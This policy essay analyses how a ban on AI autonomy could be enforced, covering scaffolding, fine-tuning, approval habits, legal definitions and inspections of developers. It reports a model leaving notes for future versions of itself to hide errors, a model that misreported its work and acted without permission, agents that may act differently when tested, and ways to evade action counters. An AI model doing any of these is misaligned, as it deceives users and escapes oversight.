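MIRI's draft treaty is meant to stop the efficiency gains at their source. It would restrict research that makes general-purpose models significantly more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for training them across scattered sites, the design of better AI chips, and advances in manufacturing those chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would stay legal. An international body would classify each restricted topic as either banned or allowed under monitoring.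 Countries could not assist work on banned topics in any way, including by funding, teaching or publishing it.

Inspectors can't find a new idea by counting chips, so they would have to watch the people who might have it. The United States and China would interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics or were working in neighbouring fields, and track their employment. They could also place auditors inside organisations whose work was hard to distinguish from restricted research, including former AI companies. Unfamiliar methods in the code of an approved training run would suggest that someone had done forbidden research.

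Whistleblowers matter more here than in the search for chips, because a research project may leave little physical evidence. The draft protects them and their families from retaliation, cancels any confidentiality agreement that would silence them, and requires countries to offer asylum.

Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because few people do the work. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and report a common belief that only hundreds of them are critical. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and tens of millions may have some basic technical knowledge of AI. Scher and colleagues admit that a few researchers with ordinary computers could pursue a different approach to AI, and that this would be hard to detect. Monitoring only those 5,000 staff would miss such researchers if they had never worked at a large company.

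Caputo thinks restrictions on ideas would probably fail. Regulators would struggle to know which ideas to control, and researchers would have to report possible breakthroughs to the government, which could easily abuse that power. Ideas also spread quickly. The Chinese company DeepSeek reproduced the main advance of OpenAI's o1 model within a few months, although OpenAI had revealed little about how it worked. Caputo would restrict information only in extremely narrow and dangerous areas.

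Scher and colleagues dislike the restrictions and acknowledge that a government could misuse the tracking of researchers. They argue that superintelligence in the hands of a few people would be a much greater threat to freedom. That may justify the monitoring to someone who shares their view of the danger, but it doesn't make the monitoring less intrusive. An interviewer who asks a scientist what she is working on and why she changed jobs learns much more about her than any chip register contains.

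### How long the cap has to last

Aguirre concedes much of the objection. He expects his caps to reach ever smaller clusters, and he accepts in *Keep the Future Human* that better algorithms may require a lower limit, or make compute such a poor guide that governments would have to regulate capability or risk directly. But he argues that a cap would still provide valuable time.

A high cap gives more time before small clusters matter, but it also permits much more powerful models from the beginning. Sixteen H100s at half speed perform about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP in a year. If the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, a capability that needs 10²⁷ FLOP today would come within their reach after about seven and a half years, and one that needs 10²⁴ FLOP after about 15 months. If it falls to a sixth each year, the 10²⁷ FLOP capability would come within reach after about four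 and a half years.

Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades. They think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might not be long enough to learn how to make superintelligence safe. Because their halt could last so long, they need research restrictions, which Aguirre doesn't need, at least at first.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defended a more modest use of compute limits. At the time, the European Union's AI Act and an American executive order, which President Trump has since revoked, both used them to decide which developers had to notify the authorities and test their models. Heim and Koessler argued that compute was the best available first filter because regulators could measure it cheaply before training began. Tests of the model would then show what precautions it needed. They expected better algorithms to make the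 filter less effective gradually, which would give regulators time to lower the limit. Regulators might also raise the limit if the models above it proved harmless, or if cheaper computing pushed too many small companies over it.

This works for a filter because its mistakes are fairly minor. If it flags a harmless model, the developer pays for some tests, whereas a cap would stop the developer from training the model at all. Their defence therefore doesn't justify an outdated hard cap. A government could replace the cap with a filter, but inspectors would then have to test the models themselves. That is more intrusive than counting FLOP, though it still doesn't require monitoring the customers.

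A compute cap keeps most of its advantage over an autonomy ban if it is high and has to last only a few years. If governments keep lowering the cap, inspectors have to visit many more owners, but they are still mainly looking for chips. Research restrictions intrude deeply on thousands of specialists, but they don't require access to an ordinary bookkeeper's email. The cap's advantage nearly disappears once governments investigate what customers use inference for, because inspectors then need the same kind of information they would need to enforce an autonomy ban.

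But better algorithms don't make the autonomy ban any easier to enforce. When a capable model needs only a few cheap chips, more people can run it at home and add the scaffolding that turns it into an agent.

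## Where an AI system's autonomy comes from

An AI system's autonomy has five sources, and the people who control them range from a handful of large developers to anyone with an account. Inspectors who count chips already look in the buildings where models are trained, but counting chips can't help them detect autonomy that comes from scaffolding.

| Source | Who controls it | Cost | Trace | Would a chip count show it? |
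|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | The developer | Months on thousands of chips | A large data centre and its power use | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning on long tasks | The developer, or a company building on an open-weight model | From a small fraction of the original training to more than all of it | Chip time and simulated workplaces | Only if the run is large |
| Fine-tuning | Anyone who has the weights | Minutes to days on a few chips | A new file of weights | Rarely |
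| Scaffolding | Whoever writes or downloads the program | A programmer's time, or nothing | Ordinary software files | No |
| Deployment configuration and habits of use | The user or employer | A few clicks | Settings and usage logs | No |

### Original training

A model first learns to predict text, and in doing so picks up the knowledge and general competence that an agent later draws on. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) cites a rule of thumb that this original training takes about six operations (FLOP) per weight for each fragment of text. Llama 3.1, an open-weight model with 405 billion weights, learned from 15 trillion fragments, so its training took roughly 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Ten thousand H100 chips at half speed would need about three months for that. Few companies can afford such a run, and it is the kind that inspectors would look for under a compute cap.

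A model's original training affects how well it can later learn to act on its own, but doesn't by itself make it do so. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a test of this by Cursor, a company whose code editor has a built-in agent. Its researchers gave three copies of a small model different amounts of extra training on code, then gave each copy the same practice on programming tasks. The copies that had become better at predicting code also did better after the practice. Because the test used only three copies of one small model, it supports the direction of the effect but little more.

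### Reinforcement learning on long tasks

The model practiced through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts a task, software scores the result, and training adjusts the weights to make the choices in the better attempts more likely. At Cursor, an attempt is a whole working session, in which the model may read files, edit them and run commands hundreds of times before it gets a score. When the session exceeds the amount of text the model can take in at once, the model writes a summary and continues from there. The final score also applies to the summaries, so the model learns to write ones that help it continue the task. This directly trains the model to work for a long time without help.

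Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with about a trillion weights, instead of doing the original training itself. It used the same method for its next model, Composer 2.5, which ranked third on an index of coding agents from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Control over this later stage has therefore already spread beyond the companies that do the original training.

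The cost of training a model further after its original training run varies enormously. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that, for a time, further training in reasoning gave gains comparable to those of larger original runs for a tiny fraction of the cost. But developers then scaled it up. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that the company used 20 times as much reinforcement learning as for the previous version, and more compute after the original training than during it. SemiAnalysis claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on the same original model, so that 18 months of its gains came from later training alone.

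An inspector counting chips would notice a run as large as these, but neither the chip count nor a power meter would show whether the model was practising week-long projects or algebra. Reinforcement learning also makes it harder to estimate FLOP from chip time. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that chips work at 15–35% of their top speed in initial training but only 5–20% in reinforcement learning, because the model spends much of its time generating attempts.

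Small training runs could go unnoticed. Running at 10% of their maximum speed, sixteen unregistered H100s would perform about 5 × 10²² FLOP in a year, half of what MIRI's draft treaty would allow for further training of an existing model. It is unclear whether that is enough to teach a model useful skills for long tasks. Epoch AI says the data on scaling up reinforcement learning is thin, and thinks the method has probably become much more efficient since OpenAI's first reasoning models.

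### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can take much less compute, because the model can learn from transcripts of someone else's trained agent. Suppose a hobbyist has 100 million tokens of transcripts from a good agent and wants an open model with 30 billion weights to imitate it. At six operations per weight per token, the training takes 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or less than 40 minutes on sixteen H100s at half speed. These chips wouldn't be on any register. The only lasting traces would be the transcripts and a new file of weights, both on the hobbyist's disk.

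A model fine-tuned to imitate an agent's successful sessions would probably fall well short of that agent, since it would get little practice at recovering from its own mistakes. But fine-tuning can also remove restraint, which may matter more. Some developers train their models to stop and ask a person when a task is ambiguous. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed twenty ways to govern models in use and found that fine-tuning removes the controls inside a model, although controls on the platform that runs it can survive. Training a model to be cautious is therefore a weak safeguard once other people have its weights.

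Fine-tuning can even happen while an agent works. Osogami describes an agent that finds a good sequence of steps by searching and then trains its own model on that sequence. An inspector looking for a distinct training run would struggle to identify when this training began and ended.

### Scaffolding

The basic agent program is only a few lines long:

1. Give the model the goal, a list of tools and a record of what has happened so far.
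2. Ask the model for the next action.
3. Carry out the action.
4. Add the result to the record.
5. Go back to step 1, unless the model reports that it has finished or the budget has run out.

Cursor's researchers write the same loop as a formula. The model picks action number *n* with probability

P(aₙ | x, a₁, y₁, …, aₙ₋₁, yₙ₋₁)

where x is the task, each a is an earlier action and each y is what came back. Training sets the weights, which determine these probabilities. The scaffolding supplies everything to the right of the bar, so it controls what the model knows about its own past. It also controls whether the chosen action happens.

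Commercial programs add to this with features such as search and file-editing tools, rules for what to store and what to forget, written guidance for particular kinds of work, and calls to other models, according to a post on scaffolding by Gundlach, Brown and colleagues. They also mention that the scaffolding of Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, leaked by accident in March 2026. People who don't want to write their own scaffolding can download a program such as OpenClaw. The program can run on a laptop while the model runs in a distant data centre, where the chips do the same kind of work as before.

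### What better scaffolding can do

The clearest recent evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. The non-profit ARC Prize, which runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (3 September 2026) that the model scored 62.7% with the standard scaffolding, or "harness", and 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own method of managing the model's memory.

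With the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The other harness also kept the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condensed the record when it grew too long. The best run with this second harness cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the best standard run, though the two runs used different reasoning settings. At the maximum reasoning setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with the other. Even with reasoning switched off, it scored 96.7% when the harness managed its memory.

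OpenAI had found something similar with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

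| Model, at maximum reasoning | Standard harness | Reasoning kept and record condensed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because OpenAI tested Sol on the public games and ARC Prize tested Astra on a partly secret set. Still, both the model and the scaffolding clearly matter. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two systems in a widely shared comparison, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol, differed in both model and scaffolding.

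The scores show that a software change can greatly increase how much a model achieves without help, with the same weights and no further training. They don't show that Astra had more autonomy with one harness than with the other, because in both cases the model chose every move without anyone's approval. People will presumably leave a more reliable agent alone for longer, but that is their decision. Some of the gap is also due to training, since OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, and the standard harness removes that reasoning after they have learned to use it. The games also have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most jobs someone might give an agent.

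Gundlach and colleagues studied a wider range of tasks, including programming, web research and scientific problems. They used published results for 18 models, many of them run on the same test with both a general-purpose scaffold and one made for that test. In the best cases, the specialised scaffold reached the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price. After allowing for price and for differences between tests, the choice of scaffold explained more of the variation in accuracy than the choice of model. But the same scaffold could help one model and hurt another.

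These results probably overstate the importance of scaffolding somewhat. The specialised scaffolds may work well only on their own tests, and most of the comparisons depend on how good one general-purpose scaffold was. All 18 models were also leading models when they came out, and including some weak ones would have made the choice of model look more important.

### Does long-task ability come mostly from training?

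A sceptic could reply that scaffolding cannot turn a poor model into a good agent. On this view, the ability to work through a long task comes from expensive training, and scaffolding only lets the model use that ability.

METR (2026) provides some of the best evidence for this. METR is a non-profit that measures a model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take skilled humans. One of its researchers tested whether commercial scaffolds beat METR's simpler ones. METR had already measured Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in ReAct, which is essentially the five-line loop above, and OpenAI's GPT-5 in Triframe, a METR scaffold in which copies of the model propose and rate each action. The researcher then ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex.

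Neither commercial scaffold, Claude Code or Codex, did significantly better. The researcher recalculated the results on many random resamples of the data, and Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of them and Codex in only 14.5%. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as much text to work with in Claude Code barely changed its time horizon.

The test could have missed a moderate difference, because time horizons are very uncertain. In a separate note, METR (2026) gives Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. The commercial scaffolds are also designed for use with a person present. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering further help, though there was no user.

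METR's result and ARC Prize's are compatible. METR compared competent scaffolds with more elaborate ones, while the standard ARC harness discarded information that the model needed. Improving scaffolding may make a large difference until it no longer hinders the model, and much less after that.

A better experiment would vary training and scaffolding separately. Researchers could save copies of one model after its original training, after light fine-tuning, and after small and large amounts of reinforcement learning, and do the same for models with more and less original training. They would then run every copy in several scaffolds, from the bare loop to a commercial product, on the same long tasks with the same budget and no human help. If good scaffolding brought the less-trained copies close to the more-trained ones, scaffolding would account for most of the autonomy. If the less-trained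 copies failed in every scaffold, the sceptic would be right that autonomy comes mainly from training.

The researchers would also need to test models in scaffolds not used in training. Otherwise they might mistake familiarity with one scaffold for general ability. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), on another coding agent, treats this as a real problem, which the agent's developers tried to reduce by training the model in several scaffolds.

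Existing studies cover only parts of this design. Cursor varied the training but kept the scaffolding fixed, METR varied the scaffolding for two strong models, and Gundlach and colleagues had no control over the models' training. Together they support a moderate version of the sceptic's view, in which training limits what an agent can do and scaffolding determines how much of that it does.

A compute cap that counts reinforcement learning would also hold back future agents, which strengthens the case for a cap. It would do much less about models that already exist. If a strong model performs as well in a simple loop as in a commercial product, the forbidden part of an illegal agent could be a few lines of code that most programmers could write from memory.

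### Permissions and habits of use

How often a person steps in depends on the deployment configuration and on what users get used to, and neither training nor scaffolding settles it. The best data on both factors come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed Claude Code sessions and nearly a million individual actions, such as running code or sending a message, taken by agents that Anthropic's customers had built.

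Half of all turns in Claude Code last less than about 45 seconds, measured from when the agent starts until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. But the longest turns grew quickly between October 2025 and January 2026, when the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It rose smoothly across model releases, which suggests that people were giving the agent more autonomy for reasons besides its improving ability. The figure then fell somewhat, possibly because many new users had joined.

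Users also supervise differently as they gain experience. Claude Code asks permission for each action by default, but people with fewer than 50 sessions let it approve everything automatically about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions this rises above 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. A regulator enforcing a ban would therefore find a large fall in supervision if it counted approvals, but might find hardly any if it checked whether anybody was watching.

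Changing these settings is free, and a great many people can do it; a later study by Anthropic covered about 235,000 Claude Code users. The changes leave a trace, but Anthropic can follow whole sessions only because Claude Code is its own product. When customers connect their own agents to its models, Anthropic cannot reliably tell which requests belong to the same task.

For those customers, Anthropic had Claude read each action in context, including the instructions and the conversation so far, and judge whether a person was involved. It estimated that 73% of actions had some human involvement, with 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex. These are upper estimates, because Claude sometimes saw a human where there was none. But an agent that looks unsupervised to Anthropic may have a person checking its work at the customer's office. So Anthropic could only estimate how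 autonomous its customers' agents were, even with software reading the content of their requests.

### One model in three jobs

Suppose the contractor who built the bookkeeper's invoice agent also maintains the firm's billing program. On Monday he asks a chat assistant why the program charges some late fees twice. The model explains the bug in one answer, and he fixes the code himself.

On Tuesday he uses the same model as a coding helper. It reads the files, proposes changes and tests them, but the scaffolding requires his approval before each of the model's forty actions. He rejects one that would have deleted a table of old invoices.

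On Wednesday evening he gives the AI a list of thirty faults and the password to the live system, turns on automatic approval and goes to bed. By morning it has taken 2,000 actions without anyone reviewing them, and they may include the deletion he refused on Tuesday.

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) rates autonomy from level 1, where a person commands each step, to level 5, where a person only monitors. The helper started at level 1, moved to level 4 when it began asking the contractor for approval, and reached level 5 when he turned the approvals off. The paper separately rates how much a system can reach and change, and the password to the live system increased that for the helper.

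The weights and the training compute were identical on all three days, and an inspector would learn little from the chips that ran the model either. If the model has a trillion weights and writes about a thousand fragments per action, one chip needs two seconds to produce Monday's output, 80 seconds for Tuesday's and 67 minutes for Wednesday night's, not counting time spent reading files. Answering one question from each of two thousand users of the chat assistant would take the same 67 minutes.

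To distinguish the overnight worker from those 2,000 people, an inspector would have to see the approval setting on the contractor's computer or a log of the agent's actions. The log would also contain the firm's invoices.

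## Defining the autonomy that is banned

How the law defines the banned autonomy determines whether the contractor breaks the law on Wednesday night and what evidence an inspector needs to prove it. A government could base the ban on a property of the model, the features of the software, the agent's permissions and approvals, or what the agent did. Only a ban on a property of the model would leave users like the contractor uninspected.

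### A limit inside the model

Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose measuring a model's agency by examining its internals. They break agency into three parts. Preference rigidity is how firmly a model keeps the same preferences from one task to the next. Independent operation is how far it proceeds on reasonable assumptions instead of asking. Goal persistence is how strongly it keeps pursuing a goal after its first attempts fail.

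While a model works, each of its layers holds a long list of numbers, h. Researchers would run the model through multi-step scenarios and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read the level of persistence, for example, from h. A second probe would supply a direction, v, in which persistence increases. Software could then adjust the model as it runs by replacing h with

h + αv

and changing α until the first probe's reading reaches a target between −1 and 1. Regulators could set a maximum for each reading, which Boddy and Joseph compare to proposed treaties that cap training compute.

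An inspector would need access to the weights and a standard set of scenarios, but not customer data. If this worked, an autonomy ban might need little more monitoring than a compute cap. Boddy and Joseph have only proposed the method and haven't yet tested it on agency, though other researchers have used such probes to read and change a chatbot's estimates of its user's age, gender, education and social status.

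Scaffolding is a more basic problem because it can supply persistence that the model lacks. The model might give up at the first obstacle, but a loop can keep sending it back to work until the invoices are paid. Anyone who has the weights could also run the model without the adjustment. A strict limit would apply even to models that score high on the probes but only answer questions.

### Banning the software

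A ban on software features must first define an agent. The textbook definition that Osogami uses covers anything that senses its environment and acts on it, which includes a thermostat. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) more narrowly describe a system that pursues a goal set by the user but chooses the means itself and revises them as it learns more. It can call on tools and other AI systems, and it acts directly, for example by making payments. They say such a system has "solution autonomy", while the user keeps "goal autonomy".

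A law could therefore forbid programs in which a language model chooses the next action and other software carries it out. To prove a breach, an inspector would have to read the program, which may be only a few lines long and stored on a laptop. The ban would cover Wednesday's unsupervised worker, but also Tuesday's helper, which waited for the contractor's approval before every action. It would probably also cover a shop's chatbot that looks up an order before replying.

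### Permissions and approval

To avoid this, the law could allow the loop and regulate what the agent may do without a person's consent. The five levels of autonomy that Safin and Balta use each take their name from the person's role:

1. The operator commands each step.
2. The collaborator works back and forth with the agent.
3. The consultant confirms the direction of the agent's plan.
4. The approver signs off on consequential actions.
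5. The observer watches and can intervene.

Their separate scale ranks agents by what they can reach. An agent at the lowest level sees only the text it receives. Agents at higher levels can use safe local tools, then read outside sources, then make changes that are easy to undo. An agent at the highest level can make changes that are hard to undo, such as payments.

Mitchell and colleagues argued in 2025 that the risk to people rises with autonomy, and that systems under meaningful human oversight offer a better balance of risk and benefit than fully autonomous ones. Their argument suggests banning everything at level 5. But Safin and Balta think that even under strict rules an organisation could run an agent at or near level 5 if it only scans new legislation and posts briefings for a supervisor, because such an agent can't change any official record. A ban that used both scales would forbid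 fewer harmless programs than one that used autonomy alone.

The inspector would need to see the agent's permissions, its approval settings and a record of who approved what. A single visit would reveal little, because the contractor can turn automatic approval off before the visit and on again afterward.

### Counting actions

Osogami would regulate conduct by limiting how many actions an agent may take before a person intervenes. He reasons that designers can exclude actions that are dangerous in themselves, such as launching a weapon, and that a short series of the remaining actions is probably safe too. But nobody can be sure of this for thousands or millions of actions that a system has chosen to serve a goal. In the simplest version, regulators would allow sequences of *T* actions once they have good evidence that all sequences of *T* − 1 actions carry very low risk.

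Developers would file a list of the actions their agent may take, a proposed limit on the number of actions in a sequence, and evidence that sequences within the limit are safe. The agent would count its own actions and stop at the limit. An inspector might need to see only the counter, which reveals much less than the firm's emails would. This approach is therefore the best hope for an autonomy ban that is based on conduct and fairly unintrusive.

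But the counter is easy to defeat. Under a limit of 100 actions, the contractor could divide Wednesday's 2,000 actions into 20 sessions, each starting from the previous session's notes. An inspector would have to read the notes to show that the sessions form a single job. The agent could also write a script that sends 500 emails and run it as one action. Osogami lets developers propose what counts as an action. When agents work together, he wants a central controller to track their joint actions, or the agents to report their actions to each other. He has no solution for agents that combine by chance, and he accepts that his scheme can't stop people who deliberately evade it, though courts could still punish them.

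It is also hard to show by testing that an agent is safe. If an agent completes *n* independent runs without a disaster, there is 95% confidence that the chance of disaster per run is below about 3/*n*. Showing that it is below one in a million therefore takes about three million clean runs. Even that would prove little about an agent that behaves well until a preset date or recognises when it is being tested. Osogami warns of both possibilities.

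| What the law bans | Evidence of a breach | Lawful uses caught by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| A model above a set level of agency | Weights and probe readings | Models that only answer questions |
| Programs in which a model picks the next action | Source code, wherever it runs | Closely supervised helpers, simple chatbots |
| Consequential actions without approval | Permissions, settings and approval records over time | Routine automatic emails and payments |
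| Long sequences of unapproved actions | Action logs, and enough content to link sessions | Long but trivial jobs, such as renaming files |

### Three test cases

The first test case is a report-writing program. Every Monday at seven, it fetches last week's sales, has a model summarise them and emails the summary to the firm's partners. The order of the steps never changes, and no person approves anything. The second is a coding agent that needs its user's permission before each action, and the user clicks "yes" every time without reading the request. The third is a trading program that follows fixed formulas, uses no language model and places thousands of orders a day.

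| | Limit on the model | Ban on model-directed programs | Approval before outside actions | At most 100 unapproved actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report writer | Legal if the model passes | Legal | Illegal | Legal, if the count restarts each week |
| Coding agent | Legal if the model passes | Illegal | Legal | Legal |
| Trading program | Legal, as there is no model to probe | Legal | Illegal | Illegal |

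The approval rule gives the worst results. It forbids the harmless report writer and an old kind of trading software, but permits the agent that nobody supervises. The limit on actions does only slightly better. A ban on model-directed programs would stop the unsupervised agent, but also an agent whose user read everything carefully.

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre singles out systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and his liability scheme is strictest for these. The trading program would fall outside this group because it can do only one thing, and the report writer because it decides so little. Inspectors could also ignore weak models, so they would have fewer people to monitor. But the coding agent may well run on a model that is both general and intelligent. Its legal status would then depend on its autonomy, which depends on whether its user reads what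 he approves.

### Approval that nobody reads

The coding agent's log records that the user approved action 17 at 14:02, and the entry would be the same if the user had spent a minute studying the action. Reed and colleagues see a clear risk that people who are supposed to check an AI system's suggestions will eventually rubber-stamp them. They leave it to the regulated firm to prevent this through training and procedures. An inspector can easily verify that a firm has held a training course, but can't tell from such a log whether users study actions before approving them.

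Safin and Balta recommend checkpoints, which are pauses at fixed steps whatever the agent has produced. An auditor can confirm that these pauses happened. Safin and Balta also describe a design in which the agent asks for help when it judges that it should. This is harder to audit because someone has to find the cases where the agent should have asked and didn't.

Approval times reveal the most extreme cases of users approving an agent's actions without reviewing them. If a careful check takes 30 seconds, 2,000 actions take nearly 17 hours, so a user who approved them all in one hour can't have checked them all carefully. But a quick approval may be reasonable when the agent is only opening a file, and a slow one may mean that the user was away from the computer. A user could also write a script that clicks "yes" after a random delay.

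An inspector could plant a harmful action among the real ones and see whether the user rejects it. This would test attention directly, but it would interfere with the firm's work, and a few trials can't establish much about thousands of approvals. Recording users' screens or eye movements would provide more evidence, but it would intrude much more on their privacy and still wouldn't prove that they understood what they saw.

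Even a conscientious user may not know what he is approving, because he often relies on the agent's own account of its plan. Reed and colleagues point out that a language model's explanation of its reasoning may be plausible but untrue. A missing approval doesn't prove neglect either, since Anthropic's experienced users auto-approved more often but also interrupted more often. A law that required approval for every action might lead users to click through the requests instead of watching what the agent does.

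### What the 2026 bills ban

The best-known American proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, bans capability. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), it would permanently prohibit superintelligence and require federal approval before anyone deployed other advanced systems. The sponsors have published two definitions of superintelligence. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines it to include systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes a different wording, "an AI that exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across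 most domains". Both versions also cover systems capable of disempowering humanity.

The wording about easy modification would require inspectors to test models with the best available scaffolding, since changing the harness alone nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3. Under either wording, though, the evidence is what a model can do in tests, which inspectors could run at the developer without reading customers' logs. This leaves open how to test safely whether a model has the power to disempower humanity.

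The sponsors address autonomy when they discuss self-improvement. Casar told reporters that the bill targets AI that builds better versions of itself without human input. In the press release reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, he adds that the bill would halt "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". A laboratory could reply that an engineer approved every step, and inspectors would again have to work out whether the engineer had read what they approved, this time within one company.

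Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act comes closest to banning autonomy. Stan (2026) reports in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* that it would forbid models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their core objectives, containment or shutdown controls on their own, until federal safeguards existed and an agency approved the activity. Staff who disabled logging or kill switches would face criminal penalties. The bill would ban only particular kinds of autonomous action, so an agent that spent a month chasing unpaid invoices could remain legal.

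Khanna's informal definition is much broader. In IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*, he describes the target as "AI that can train itself", a capability he says nobody has yet. But AlphaGo Zero trained itself by playing Go, and few people would call it a threat to civilisation. To exclude such programs, the law would have to specify how general a system must be and how much of its training a person must direct.

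Another Senate bill, S. 2938, includes long-term autonomous operation in its definition of superintelligence, according to Congress Docket, a website that summarises legislation. The British bill would ban systems able to defeat human authorities, which is also a test of capability. None of these proposals bans autonomy itself, and bills on rogue agents, such as the Stop Rogue AI Act, deal with a narrower problem.

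None of the American proposals is close to becoming law. The Standard reports that the Sanders and Casar bills, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, went to committees in the Senate and the House. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 lapses. At the end of September, Khanna had shared only a summary of his bill.

### A clear number can measure the wrong thing

The Sanders and Casar proposal also contains a compute threshold. During its temporary pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a system that had used at least 10²⁵ operations (FLOP) in training. Two inspectors with the same accurate training records should agree on whether a model reached that threshold, whereas lawyers could argue for years about whether it exceeds human performance "across most domains".

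Legal limits on AI might not reflect how dangerous a system is. Llama 3.1, an open-weight model trained with roughly 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would count as an advanced system under the House bill but not under S. 2938, which sets the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, even though the model is equally dangerous in both cases. Osogami calls such thresholds arbitrary and without scientific grounding, but his own limit on actions would be open to the same criticism if regulators chose it without good evidence.

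Enforcing the pause could also require wider inspection, even though a clear numerical threshold determines which models it covers. A hobbyist who fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on a few rented chips would apparently break the rule, and monitoring large training runs would not reveal it. Inspectors would have to find everyone who modifies a covered model.

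## Inspecting the companies that train models

If inspectors could enforce an autonomy ban entirely at the companies that train models, they would not need to monitor users' private data, such as a bookkeeper's email. There is some evidence that they could. Scaffolding can't take an agent much further than the model's training allows, and few companies can afford large-scale reinforcement learning on long tasks. A narrow ban could therefore forbid developers from training or releasing any model that can work unsupervised for longer than, say, a day. Users could still write any scaffolding they liked, because it would not let a lawful model work unsupervised for much longer than that.

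### From the training plan to the released model

Enforcement of a ban on AI autonomy would begin before a training run, when the company would declare which model it meant to train further, on what kinds of task, how long each attempt could last and what would earn a reward. Under a compute cap, it would report only the total FLOP. The longer declaration reveals more about the company's plans, because a rival who learned that it was training on simulated insurance claims could guess what it planned to sell next.

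To check the declaration, inspectors would read the reinforcement-learning tasks. A task usually has a simulated workplace, a limit on the length of an attempt, and a scorer, the program that grades the result. Suppose the scorer gives one point for a finished job and deducts *c* points whenever the model asks a person a question, and that asking raises the chance of success from 80% to 85%. Asking then adds 0.05 points on average before the deduction, so training encourages the model to ask if *c* is 0.02 but to carry on alone if *c* is 0.1. Both runs could use the same chips and about the same FLOP, so an inspector would need the source code, or records of the model's attempts, to tell them apart.

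Inspectors would want those records anyway, since training can produce behaviour that nobody intended. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* mentions that during training, OpenAI caught GPT-5.6 Sol leaving instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors from users. A large run produces far more text than anyone can read, so inspectors would have to rely on samples and search software. If a company trains on records of its customers' work, the samples could include some of those.

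Inspectors would test the finished model before release. Boddy and Joseph want regulators to require such tests, as they require crash tests for cars, to check whether a system stays controllable and within its permitted level of agency under adversarial conditions. Testers could give the model a long job in a simulated office and record how far it gets and whether it stops to ask when its instructions run out. This would show what the model can do, but not how the company made it. If inspectors also used Boddy and Joseph's probes, they would presumably have to run them on the company's machines, because anyone who copies the weights has the model.

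OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of results from its own tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, quoted in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, pushed ahead without asking users for permission, and sometimes reached for outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI chose these tests and could have ignored the results, but the results suggest that testers can detect something close to excessive autonomy without reading customers' logs.

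Finally, inspectors would check that the released model is the one they tested, because a company could submit a cautious model and sell a less cautious one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes protected hardware that could confirm that the tested and released models have the same weights and code. A simpler method is to compare fingerprints, which are short numbers computed from all the weights that change if any weight changes. But inspectors must be sure that the fingerprint comes from the machines that serve customers. Companies also compress and update their models, and each new version has a new fingerprint.

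| What inspectors check | What they read | What it could give away |
|---|---|---|
| Total FLOP, under a compute cap | One number per run, with chip or power records to support it | Roughly what the company spent |
| Purpose of each run | Kinds of task, length of attempts, rewards | Plans for future products |
| Tasks and data | Source code and samples of the model's attempts | Training methods, and any customer records in the data |
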